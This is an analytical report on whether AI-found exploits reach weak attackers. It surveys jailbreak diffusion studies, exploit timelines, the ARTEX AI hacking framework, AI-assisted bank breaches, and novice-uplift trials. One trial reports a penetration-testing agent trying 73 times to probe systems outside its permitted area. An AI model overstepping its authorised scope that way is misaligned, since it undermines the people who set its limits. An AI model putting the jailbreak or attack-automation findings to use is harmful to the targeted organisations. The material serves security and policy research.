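People wrote most of the jailbreaks in this evidence, which is its main weakness. Piet and colleagues left machine-generated ones out of their main data because they were rarer, more expensive and required more expertise. The studies therefore show how explanations spread between people, but not how a machine's discovery first reaches them. People can read and adapt some of the jailbreaks that automated search finds, but can only copy others.

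Once someone posts a readable jailbreak, it probably spreads the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it. A jailbreak that people can copy but not understand might spread just as fast, but few of its users could get it working again after a patch. The biggest difference between human and machine discoveries may be whether and how soon they are posted. Hobbyists on forums had little reason to wait, while a laboratory running an automated search may report what it finds to the developer and never post it.

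### What does a weak attacker get out of it?

These studies count a jailbreak as successful if the model answers, whether or not the answer is useful. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 41% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions, including 97% of those on political lobbying and 78% of those asking for legal opinions. A jailbreak adds little on those two topics, but it raised the success rate for questions about illegal activity from 5% to 52%.

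Some jailbreaks also made the answers worse. One family of jailbreaks told the model to be offensive. When the researchers used it to ask about joint pain, the reply suggested painkillers or perhaps chopping off the arms.

Yu and colleagues had human raters score each answer 0 if it was a refusal, 1 if it was uninformative, 2 if it was general and 3 if it was detailed. They ran each combination of jailbreak and question five times and kept the highest score, but the averages for different kinds of jailbreak were still only between 0.70 and 0.95. The scores varied widely, so a low average doesn't rule out detailed answers. Four of the 448 jailbreaks got past refusals more than half the time across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and a weak attacker needs to find only one of those.

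Whether a detailed answer helps depends on what the attacker asked for. Anyone who gets a fake news story can post it immediately. An attacker who gets instructions still has to carry them out, and someone with little skill in the field would struggle to notice a wrong or missing step. None of these studies tested whether a weak attacker could carry out what a jailbroken model told them to do.

An attacker may also not need a jailbreak. Dolly, a freely available model from 2023, answered 86% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without one. Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that attackers still had good reason to jailbreak commercial models, because free models were often less capable and the larger ones needed at least 100 to 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. That argument weakens as free models improve and become cheaper to run.

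## How fast do software exploits spread once they are public?

A jailbreak is ready to use as soon as someone posts it, because the text is the exploit. A flaw in ordinary software usually becomes public in stages, each of which leaves an attacker less to work out. People learn that the flaw exists, then roughly where it is, and often only later get code they can run.

### From a private flaw to routine scanning

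At first only a few people know about a software flaw, and they may already be exploiting it. CrowdSec is a security company that collects reports of attacks from servers in 190 countries. Its *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers at five internet addresses were exploiting 42 days before researchers published it.

A flaw usually becomes public through an advisory, a notice that identifies the affected software and how serious the problem is. Attackers learn from it that the flaw exists, but they may still have to do most of the work of finding and exploiting it. Ideally, the software's maker releases a patch the same day or soon after. Someone may then publish a "proof of concept", a program that shows the flaw is real. It helps the software's maker understand the flaw and antivirus companies recognise attacks, but attackers can also adapt it.

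The next stage is a packaged tool such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that saves users from writing their own. Newer tools add an AI model. In iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, the developer of one such tool, HexStrike AI, accepts the comparison with Metasploit but says that HexStrike studies each target and changes its approach automatically. If that works, the tool can adapt attacks for users who lack the skill to do so themselves. iTnews noted that nobody had independently tested HexStrike.

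Eventually, attackers scan for the flaw routinely, using programs that try the exploit on one address after another. This can go on for decades. CrowdSec's list of the 50 most exploited flaws includes some from 2002, 2012 and 2013. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, shows that attackers were still trying flaws from 2017, 2018 and 2019 on decoy servers in the first week of September 2026.

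CrowdSec tracked attempts to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in web software, from its publication in December 2025. In the first four days, 887 IP addresses tried to exploit it, or about 220 per day. Between 9 December and 31 May, 308,473 did, or about 1,770 per day, roughly eight times the earlier rate. The busiest day came eight days after publication, with 10,674 addresses.

The number of attackers probably grew by less than that. In the week of disclosure, 3% of the addresses belonged to large cloud companies, and a week later about 80% did. Attackers were renting servers and discarding them, so one person could account for many addresses. The figures also can't separate the effect of packaged tools from the effect of publicity, because both arrived at about the same time.

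### How a patch gives away the flaw

A patch can reveal a flaw because anyone with both versions of the program can compare them. Most of the code stays the same, so the few changes show where the problem was and often what it was. If the new version checks the length of a name before storing it, the old version presumably didn't. An attacker still has to work out how to exploit the mistake, but no longer has to search the whole program for it. Casinos gave players a similar hint in 1964, when they introduced a reshuffling rule that confirmed the value of tracking the cards left in the deck.

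Leaving the details out of an advisory gives only limited protection, because attackers can look for the flaw by comparing the software before and after the patch. This is easiest when the source code is public. Otherwise, they have to compare the machine code, which takes more skill or a program that can do it.

A patch protects only those who install it, and people have reasons to wait. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites one study that found new bugs in over 10% of security patches, and another that found a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems. It also cites Stefan Frei's work on flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007, which found that 94% of the exploits in three public archives were created within 30 days of disclosure. Attackers never used some of these exploits, and Frei's figure doesn't show how many came from studying a patch.

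### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras studied how attackers use a software flaw before the public knows about it. Because antivirus software can't easily recognise an attack that nobody knows about, they started with files that the antivirus company Symantec had eventually linked to a particular flaw, then searched its records of past downloads to see when those files first appeared. The records covered about 300 million different files on 11 million computers, whose owners had agreed to share the data.

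"Before We Knew It", a study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011 that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. The attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. For 13 of the 18 flaws, the files used in the attacks had reached 23 or fewer of the computers. But a private exploit can also spread widely. The Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

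After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, and the number of different malicious files using each flaw rose by a factor of between 183 and 85,000. Some of these files were probably repackaged copies of the same exploit, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain such a large rise. They thought other attackers were reusing exploits that had already worked.

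The size of the increase is uncertain because the researchers measured attacks differently before and after disclosure. Before disclosure, they counted downloads of malicious programs. Afterwards, they counted antivirus detections, including attacks hidden in documents, which the download records didn't cover. This makes the early attacks look rarer than they were. Even if the early count missed 99 of every 100 attacks, the largest increases would remain large. A 100,000-fold rise would become a 1,000-fold rise, but a twofold rise would disappear.

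Disclosure may not have caused all of the increase, either, because an attack that is already growing is more likely to be noticed and then disclosed. Still, attackers went from using most of these flaws against a handful of targets to using them widely, as we would expect if many more people can copy an exploit than can find one.

Bilge and Dumitras also looked at flaws that attackers began to use only after disclosure. For 42% of these, exploits showed up on people's computers within 30 days.

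### Does it matter how the flaw becomes public?

Someone who finds a software flaw can tell everyone at once, called full disclosure, or use coordinated disclosure, also called limited disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on flaws disclosed each way, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms.

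After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached more of the firms than after limited disclosure. They also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. In a summary for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that publicity also makes defenders act faster, and that attackers move on once an exploit stops working. The researchers therefore don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

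The equal totals don't contradict the huge increases that Bilge and Dumitras found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Bilge and Dumitras compared attacks before and after a flaw became public, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making a flaw public, both of which let attackers learn about it.

Equal numbers of attacks don't necessarily do equal harm, because earlier attacks find more systems unpatched. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days. An attack on day 10 then finds 79% of systems open, and an attack on day 60 finds 25%. If full disclosure moved the attack from day 60 to day 10 but made owners patch twice as fast, the attack would still find 63% open. In this made-up example, full disclosure does more harm even though it speeds up patching. The alerts don't show whether it does more harm in practice, because they record attempts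 rather than successful break-ins. The flaws that people chose to disclose fully may also have differed from the others in ways that affected attackers.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may deliberately take advantage of periods when defenders are busy.

### Three days or 272?

Recent figures for the time between disclosure and exploitation range from days to months. The security company Rapid7 measured an average of three days in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the median is 272 days (Heaton, 2026, *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*). VulnCheck's median is 80 days.

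| Source | Flaws counted | Time from disclosure to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, reported by Pogorelec | 43 serious flaws newly exploited in July to September 2026 | Average of 3 days, 71% within a week |
| CrowdSec | 332 exploited flaws, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day, 63% within a week, 85% within 30 days |
| VulnCheck | Exploited flaws, first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days |
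| Heaton | 1,656 flaws in the US government catalogue | Median of 272 days, 23% within a week, 47% after more than a year |

Part of the difference comes from which flaws each source includes. A study of recently disclosed flaws can't include long delays, because not enough time has passed. Suppose attackers start using five flaws after 3 days and another five after 300 days. A study that stops after three months would include only the first five, so its average would be 3 days instead of about 150. CrowdSec also counts only flaws that attackers can reach over the internet, which are the easiest to attack in bulk. Of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's data, 34 could be exploited without a password or any action by the victim.

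Rapid7's "average" is probably a median. If 29% of the flaws took more than a week, those alone would add over two days to the mean, and the other 71% would have to average about a day or less for the mean to match Rapid7's figure.

Heaton's median of 272 days has the opposite problem and must be too long, though we can't tell by how much. As Zero Day Clock warns, the date on a catalogue entry shows when someone listed the flaw, not when attacks began. The US catalogue started only in November 2021, so a flaw from 2017 counts as a delay of at least four years even if attackers used it in its first week. Even so, 13% of Heaton's entries were in the catalogue by the day the flaw was published, and many of those were presumably zero-days.

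All these figures also leave out flaws that attackers never use, which are the great majority. They record only the first known attack on each flaw, which may be the work of one expert. Less skilled attackers are more likely to join later, when attacks are widespread. Attacks on React2Shell, for example, peaked more than a week after publication.

Attacks are likely starting sooner than they used to. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. In CrowdSec's data, the share of newly announced flaws that attackers used within 90 days rose from 8% in late 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The real increase is probably smaller, because some of the rise may come from CrowdSec getting better at seeing attacks. VulnCheck noted that CrowdSec's reporting "scaled significantly in 2025".

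The delay matters because owners patch slowly. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use. If owners patch half of the remaining systems every 87 days, an attacker who arrives after 3 days finds 98% of them unpatched. One who arrives after 80 days finds 53%, and one who arrives after 272 days finds 11%. The earlier threat model assumed 30 days, so using 87 days makes its exposure almost three times as large.

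Since June 2026, US federal agencies have had 72 hours to fix the most dangerous exploited flaws in systems that face the internet. But CrowdSec reports that attacks on more than a third of the 332 flaws it studied began within 24 hours.

### ARTEX after its developer withdrew it

ARTEX is a free program that uses AI to break into computer systems. The user connects a language model of their choice, and ARTEX creates a group of agents that handle different parts of an attack, from studying the target to stealing its data (Cox, 2026, *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*). It is a tool for penetration testing, in which a system's owner asks someone to attack it to find its weaknesses.

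An exploit stops working when the owner patches the flaw, but ARTEX can look for another. The flaws are mostly familiar. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says that such tools do what human attackers would do, only faster and against more targets. Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, another security company, says, "Even my grandmother can use it." Both companies sell protection, and neither man was describing a test with beginners. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) also warns that such tools reduce the skill an attacker needs.

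In a November 2026 notice, the FBI said that attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August (gHale, 2026, *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*). The targets included banks, hospitals, factories and governments. ABC News adds that in some attacks, the attackers gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing the target.

On 8 October 2026 the developer, who goes by Autumn-27, removed ARTEX from GitHub. Autumn-27 wrote that the attacks ran "entirely counter to my original intent" and that ARTEX would become closed source. But an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. Cox later spoke to several people who were offering the code to anyone who wanted it.

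Researchers at the security company Intezer tracked what happened next, and The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives their figures. Each user runs ARTEX from a web page called a console, and every version of the console has the same small icon. The researchers searched for that icon in records of the public internet from 1 June to 24 November.

Of the 8,427 consoles found, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data. By then, other GitHub users had made more than 6,900 copies of the English translation. On 20 November, users were making a new copy about every two minutes.

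The count is an unreliable measure of how many people were using ARTEX. Each internet address counts as a separate console, so a console is counted again whenever it moves to a new server. The median console was reachable for 8 days, and someone who moved theirs every 8 days from the removal until the end of the data would be counted about six times. Many of the consoles belonged to researchers or to teams testing their own employers' systems. On the other hand, the search could find only consoles visible on the public internet, so it missed any that were hidden.

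On 5 November, Censys, a company that maps the internet, reported a lower count of 1,465 machines with exposed consoles (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). The 4,200 figure may be higher because of almost three more weeks of growth, a different counting method, or both.

The figures don't show that removing the code caused the growth, which had clearly begun earlier. The Hacker News suggests that it did, writing that the removal "was supposed to slow it down" and that "the opposite happened." By subtraction, 831 consoles appeared before the removal. If June and July were no busier than August, fewer than 130 of them appeared by the end of August and at least 700 between 1 September and 7 October, or more than 130 a week. So the weekly rate had already risen more than tenfold before Autumn-27 did anything.

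Publicity could explain much of the later growth. Security companies had linked ARTEX to government-backed hackers before the removal, Microsoft published a report on it on 21 October, and the FBI issued its warning in November. The translation let people who don't read Chinese use it, although 80% of the consoles with a readable title still used the Chinese version. The removal may have drawn attention to ARTEX and encouraged people to save copies. It may also have slowed the growth a little, but we don't know how many consoles there would have been if the original had stayed online.

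The figures do show that the removal failed to stop the spread. Nevada could ban blackjack computers with some effect because someone had to build and sell each physical device, whereas anyone who had downloaded ARTEX could share it for free. Autumn-27 could stop improving the original but could not recall it, and other people were already publishing their own versions.

### A thousand Linux exploits in 30 hours

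ARTEX makes known kinds of attack easier to carry out. OpenAI has measured how quickly and cheaply a machine can create new exploits. On 4 November 2026 it announced the results of a run on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, using an AI model it had not yet released. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that agents searched the code for possible flaws, tried to reproduce each one on an isolated system, tested whether an attacker could use it, and wrote patches. Human researchers reviewed the work before reporting a flaw to Linux's maintainers.

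The agents identified 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them (75%) within 30 hours, about one a minute. They then produced 948 working exploits that would let an ordinary user of a computer take complete control of it. OpenAI had announced 24 such exploits in June.

The run cost $1,213,430 at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, or about $1,280 per exploit, including failed attempts. Bilge and Dumitras reported that in 2012 buyers paid between $5,000 and $250,000 for a new vulnerability. The comparison is loose because the highest prices were for flaws in the most popular software, and an exploit that works over the internet is worth more than one that requires an account on the machine. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its results.

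The agents had to find the flaws themselves, so the $1,280 covers discovery as well as the exploit. Starting from a published patch should usually cost less, though we can't tell from OpenAI's run how much less. Attackers with a comparable model could go from patch to exploit in hours, without waiting for a public demonstration or a packaged tool. The run doesn't show that they can do this today, because they didn't have the model OpenAI used.

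At $1,280 per exploit, the earlier hypothetical attack that would earn $20,000 could be profitable even if nobody published an explanation. But these Linux exploits wouldn't be enough on their own, because the attacker first needs to get into the computer some other way.

OpenAI's agents wrote patches to protect Linux users, but each patch will also show attackers where a flaw was. Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had its greatest effect during busy periods, and hundreds of patches released close together will create such a period. Defenders were already busy before OpenAI's run. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), quoted in The Hacker News, the number of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and the number Google rated high-risk rose from 131 to 350.

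## Are weak attackers already using exploits that machines found?

Experts ran OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel and checked the results. A weak attacker could benefit from what such a search finds in three ways. They could learn the exploit and carry it out without the machine, as Pelrine did in Go. An AI could guide them step by step, though they may be unable to continue once it stops answering. Or they could start an automated tool, such as ARTEX, and let it do everything.

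The difference matters to defenders, because secrecy can keep people from learning an exploit but can't keep a tool from finding it again.

### A reporter's first vulnerability

In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, published in November 2026, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop with no coding experience described finding a new software flaw in six hours with two free AI models (Otto, 2026). The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website software WordPress with more than 40,000 active installations. It could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. Patchstack, a company that catalogues WordPress flaws, confirmed it within 24 hours.

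Otto had a lot of help from Google's Gemini. It suggested examining software that was popular enough to matter but less closely studied than Linux, and recommended WordPress add-ons, particularly those that manage files. Its instructions covered what to install and what to search for in the code. Otto didn't understand the search term and treated such terms "like directions on a map." Gemini explained new concepts as they came up. Otto also knew the basics of the security industry from reporting on it, and knew that attackers had exploited similar file-handling software before.

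This is a case of guidance, and the flaw was new. It shows that some kinds of flaw have become much easier to discover, but it is weaker evidence about how hard they are to use, because Otto reported the flaw and attacked nobody. An attacker would still have to choose a site worth attacking and trick its administrator. Otto learned some concepts along the way, but we don't know whether those would be enough to find another flaw without the AI.

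Otto concludes that thousands of other people must be discovering that they can do the same. That is plausible, but we can't infer from one success how often such attempts succeed, and a reporter who found nothing would have had less reason to write about it. Otto got the idea from a talk by Michael Aiello of OpenAI about worthless AI-generated bug reports overwhelming the people who maintain free software. Many people with similar tools are evidently reporting flaws that don't exist.

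### Two machine-found flaws that attackers used

In July 2026 attackers were widely exploiting two flaws in WordPress itself. AI had helped find the weakness and turn it into a working attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*. Patches were already available, but millions of sites may still have been exposed. The finder was an experienced researcher who used OpenAI's latest model to develop the exploit, according to Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*.

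A similar scare in October involved PHP, the programming language that WordPress and much of the web run on. Booth (2026) reports in *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* that researchers rushed to patch a major flaw that AI had discovered, while details leaked online and attempted exploits surged.

These two cases come closest to a machine finding an exploit and ordinary people then using it. But we can't tell whether each attacker read and understood the details, copied a script, or gave the details to an AI agent and told it to attack. A few people with automated scanners can also make a very large number of attempts. The surge shows that machine-found flaws reach attackers quickly, but it doesn't show that weak attackers were among them.

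### The attacks on South Korean banks

A series of break-ins at South Korean financial companies became public on 30 September 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, counts at least seven companies and 68,000 people whose personal data the attacks exposed. Shinhan Bank accounted for about 25,000 of them. Two other large banks, KB Kookmin and Hana, reported 119 and 89, according to Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. The attackers probably reached Shinhan's data through a service for loan recruiters, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea’s Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026).

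The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker had used ARTEX with three language models, in separate sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. This makes the Korean attacks a case of automation, perhaps with some guidance, since a user can talk to Claude Code while it works. ARTEX mostly looks for familiar kinds of weakness, so the attacker probably didn't need a newly discovered flaw.

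We don't know how skilled the attacker was, so these attacks don't establish President Lee Jae Myung's claim that it had become possible "to use AI to hack with ease even without specialized skills," though it may be true. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that, as of 8 October, police were still considering both a lone attacker and an organised group. CrowdStrike suspected a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The clues apparently included a security researcher's résumé connected with one of the Claude Code sessions, which would make the attacker a professional if the résumé was their own.

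Even if one person broke into seven companies using AI, that would mainly show how much labour AI can save. It would not show that beginners can do the same, because a lone attacker, even a young one, can be an expert. It would still be bad news for banks, since a shortage of attackers' labour may have protected many companies until now.

### More attacks, but by whom?

Google also reported in autumn 2026 that an AI framework had turned flaws into working exploits during real attacks without human help, though the flaws apparently already had patches. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that criminals and APTs (persistent, often state-backed groups) are increasingly using AI, and that some deploy several agents at once to speed up complicated break-ins. Such groups are often already skilled.

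In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least about eight times the daily rate in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of attackers, because one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

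The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave the most sceptical account. CyberScoop reported on 24 November that the centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. But the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

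If the centre is right, attackers are mostly using machines to exploit old flaws more efficiently, and machines' discovery of new flaws has contributed little to the rise so far. This is only partly reassuring, because many owners are slow to install patches, and cheap automated tools make an attack in the meantime more likely.

Anthropic has tried to measure the skill of people who misuse its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's intentions, how much the AI could contribute and the possible harm. Claude graded each user's technical skill from their prompts and tools.

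Skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill account for about 8% of the differences in risk. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say more people with low or middling skill were using Claude during live attacks as well as to prepare for them.

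These results suggest that AI is helping weak attackers, but they depend on a rough measure of skill. An expert in a hurry may type short, careless requests, and a novice may paste in an expert's instructions. Misjudging skill in these ways would make it look less important than it is. The risk score measures how much help the AI could have given, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

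Most of the accounts also used Claude for preparation. About 69% used it to develop tools, mainly malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The account with the highest score clearly didn't belong to a weak attacker, since it was run by a spying operation that had built its own system around Claude Code to automate large parts of its attacks.

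### What happened when researchers tested novices?

A trial can answer the question that incident reports leave open, because the researchers know who is taking part. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one, which the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half had no AI. Everyone attempted attacks on practice systems, including three attacks that they had to carry out from start to finish.

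On the easiest of the three, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that the AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If it gave them skills, that is a small sign of teaching. The models' refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

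In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues compared novices who received code written by AI models of mid-2025 with novices who could only search the internet. The 38 participants made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those with code got 0.88 steps further on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly two steps.

A second analysis was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with code would do better than one without it, but the confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected if the code made no difference.

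Che and colleagues also found that code helped the weaker participants most. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this gain may be chance, since people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next even without help. Giving someone finished code is also more like handing them an object than teaching them.

The best evidence that AI can teach comes from a study of reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each, with AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. With AI, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and the AI's false claims about vulnerabilities sometimes made them do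 worse.

These novices had some experience, though, because the researchers looked for people who had already used AI for reverse engineering, including students who had taken courses on malicious software. The researchers measured how well people understood a program while they had the AI to explain it, and understanding a program is only one step towards attacking it.

A contest on the training site Hack The Box led to opposite accounts of who benefits from AI. About 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI gave lower-ranked teams the largest advantage in solving challenges. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) instead emphasises the best teams, whose output rose by up to 4.1 times,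 and reports weaker results for less skilled ones. The organisers didn't assign AI to teams at random, so differences between the teams could explain either pattern.

### From chatbots to agents

The RAND trial tested people using 2025 AI models, and its results went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running two models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. They used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. The trial's participants had mostly failed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

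Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. This is probably right for these challenges, but the researchers ran the agent themselves and did not test it with novices. Nobody was defending the practice systems, so we also don't know how often a novice's agent would get caught.

Money can replace some of an attacker's skill. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested agents on two simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Letting an agent process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%, which required a larger budget but no particular technical skill from the person in charge.

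Experienced people still seem to add something that an agent working alone lacks. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs by their penetration testing experience and gave one person in each pair access to Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the Korean attacker also used. Everyone had eight hours to examine a practice network. Those with AI reported an average of 15.3 valid findings, and those without it reported 5.6.

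The researchers also let the agent work alone. It made 22 findings, more than the average for either group, but never got past the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, as did 3 of the 20 without it. In nearly half of their interventions, the people with AI told it what to do next.

This suggests that someone who only starts a tool may find many surface flaws and then get stuck where an experienced person would carry on. But the agent had only one run, and a stronger model might have got further. The agent also tried 73 times to examine systems outside the permitted area. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but stray activity like this gives defenders more chances to notice an attack.

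### How much evidence is there for teaching?

The cases fall mostly under guidance and automation:

| Case | Route | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Otto's WordPress add-on | Guidance | New |
| WordPress attacks, July 2026 | Unknown | Found with AI's help, patched before the mass attacks |
| PHP attacks, October 2026 | Unknown | New, found by AI |
| South Korean banks | Automation, perhaps with guidance | Probably known |
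| Google's report | Automation | Apparently known and patched |
| UK centre's assessment | Automation | Mostly known, since the attacks were not novel |
| Japanese breach reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's banned accounts | Mostly guidance, some automation | Unknown |
| Aguirre and colleagues' trial | Guidance, with some signs of teaching | Practice systems |
| Che and colleagues' trial | Ready-made code | Practice tasks |
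| Basque and colleagues' trial | Guidance that may also teach | Practice programs |
| Hack The Box contest | Guidance and automation | Practice challenges |
| Yu and colleagues' trial | Guidance for people, automation for the lone agent | Practice network |
| Sperisen and colleagues' and AISI's tests | Automation | Practice systems |

None of these cases shows a weak attacker learning a machine-found exploit and then using it without the machine. The clearest examples of people doing this still come from Go and video games, and even there most of the successful learners were highly skilled. Uber's attackers learned their method from forum posts, but there is no sign that a machine discovered it.

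The evidence for automation is much stronger, at least for what the tools can do. Agents can carry out attacks that were beyond most of RAND's participants in 2025, and criminals are using such agents against real companies. We lack good evidence that those criminals are novices. The evidence for guidance consists of one reporter's success and several trials, most of them using outdated models, that found small or uncertain effects.

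Teaching could be more common than these cases suggest, because it is hard to detect. A person who understands an exploit and a person who copies a script can leave the same traces on a victim's computer. Some of the people behind the PHP and WordPress attacks may well have learned from published explanations.

But weak attackers also have less reason to learn now. If an agent can complete an attack for a few dollars, studying the method is a waste of time for someone who only wants the result. Teaching probably matters more where an agent can't do the work, such as when the attacker has to be physically present, or where every model the attacker can get refuses to help.

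Researchers could test this directly by explaining a machine-found exploit to novices, taking the AI away, and asking them a week later to use the exploit on a slightly different practice system. None of the trials above did this.

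## How should flaws found by machines in bulk be disclosed?

Anyone who uses AI to search popular software for flaws can find thousands that nobody has fixed, and then has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Security researchers argued about this long before AI, and both sides have a good case.

Supporters of full disclosure think that a software vendor has little reason to hurry while a flaw stays secret. Publishing the flaw pressures the vendor to act and lets owners protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. Supporters of secrecy reply that attackers also learn from a public explanation, and that most of them would never have found the flaw themselves.

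### Why publication suits software better than locks

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why the right approach to disclosure differs between fields. The harm from publishing depends on whether attackers would have gained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit depends on whether defenders already knew, whether a good fix exists, and whether it can reach everyone who needs it.

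Software usually does well on these tests. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Locks do worse. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, since the plans for a uranium centrifuge help someone build a bomb but not a better shelter.

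The people who gain most from a publication are those who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It can widen because only a handful of people could have made the discovery (the "Einstein case") or because almost anyone can apply it (the "script kiddie" case). A teachable exploit found by a machine can be both very hard to discover and easy to apply, so publishing it may create more new attackers than publishing almost any other kind of flaw.

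But if many people can get an AI model to find the same flaw, they don't need the publication, so the zone shrinks again. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a contest between vendors, users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw. In this model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker could search for an unknown flaw with little effort. Machine search that takes little effort therefore strengthens the case for disclosure.

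### How long should a vendor get?

Most people now accept coordinated disclosure, with a private report and a deadline, as a compromise. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled how long the deadline should be. In simplified form, the vendor releases a patch at time *τ*, and a public body publishes the flaw at time *T*:

vendor's cost = *C*(*τ*) + *λL*(*τ*, *T*)

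society's cost = *C*(*τ*) + *L*(*τ*, *T*)

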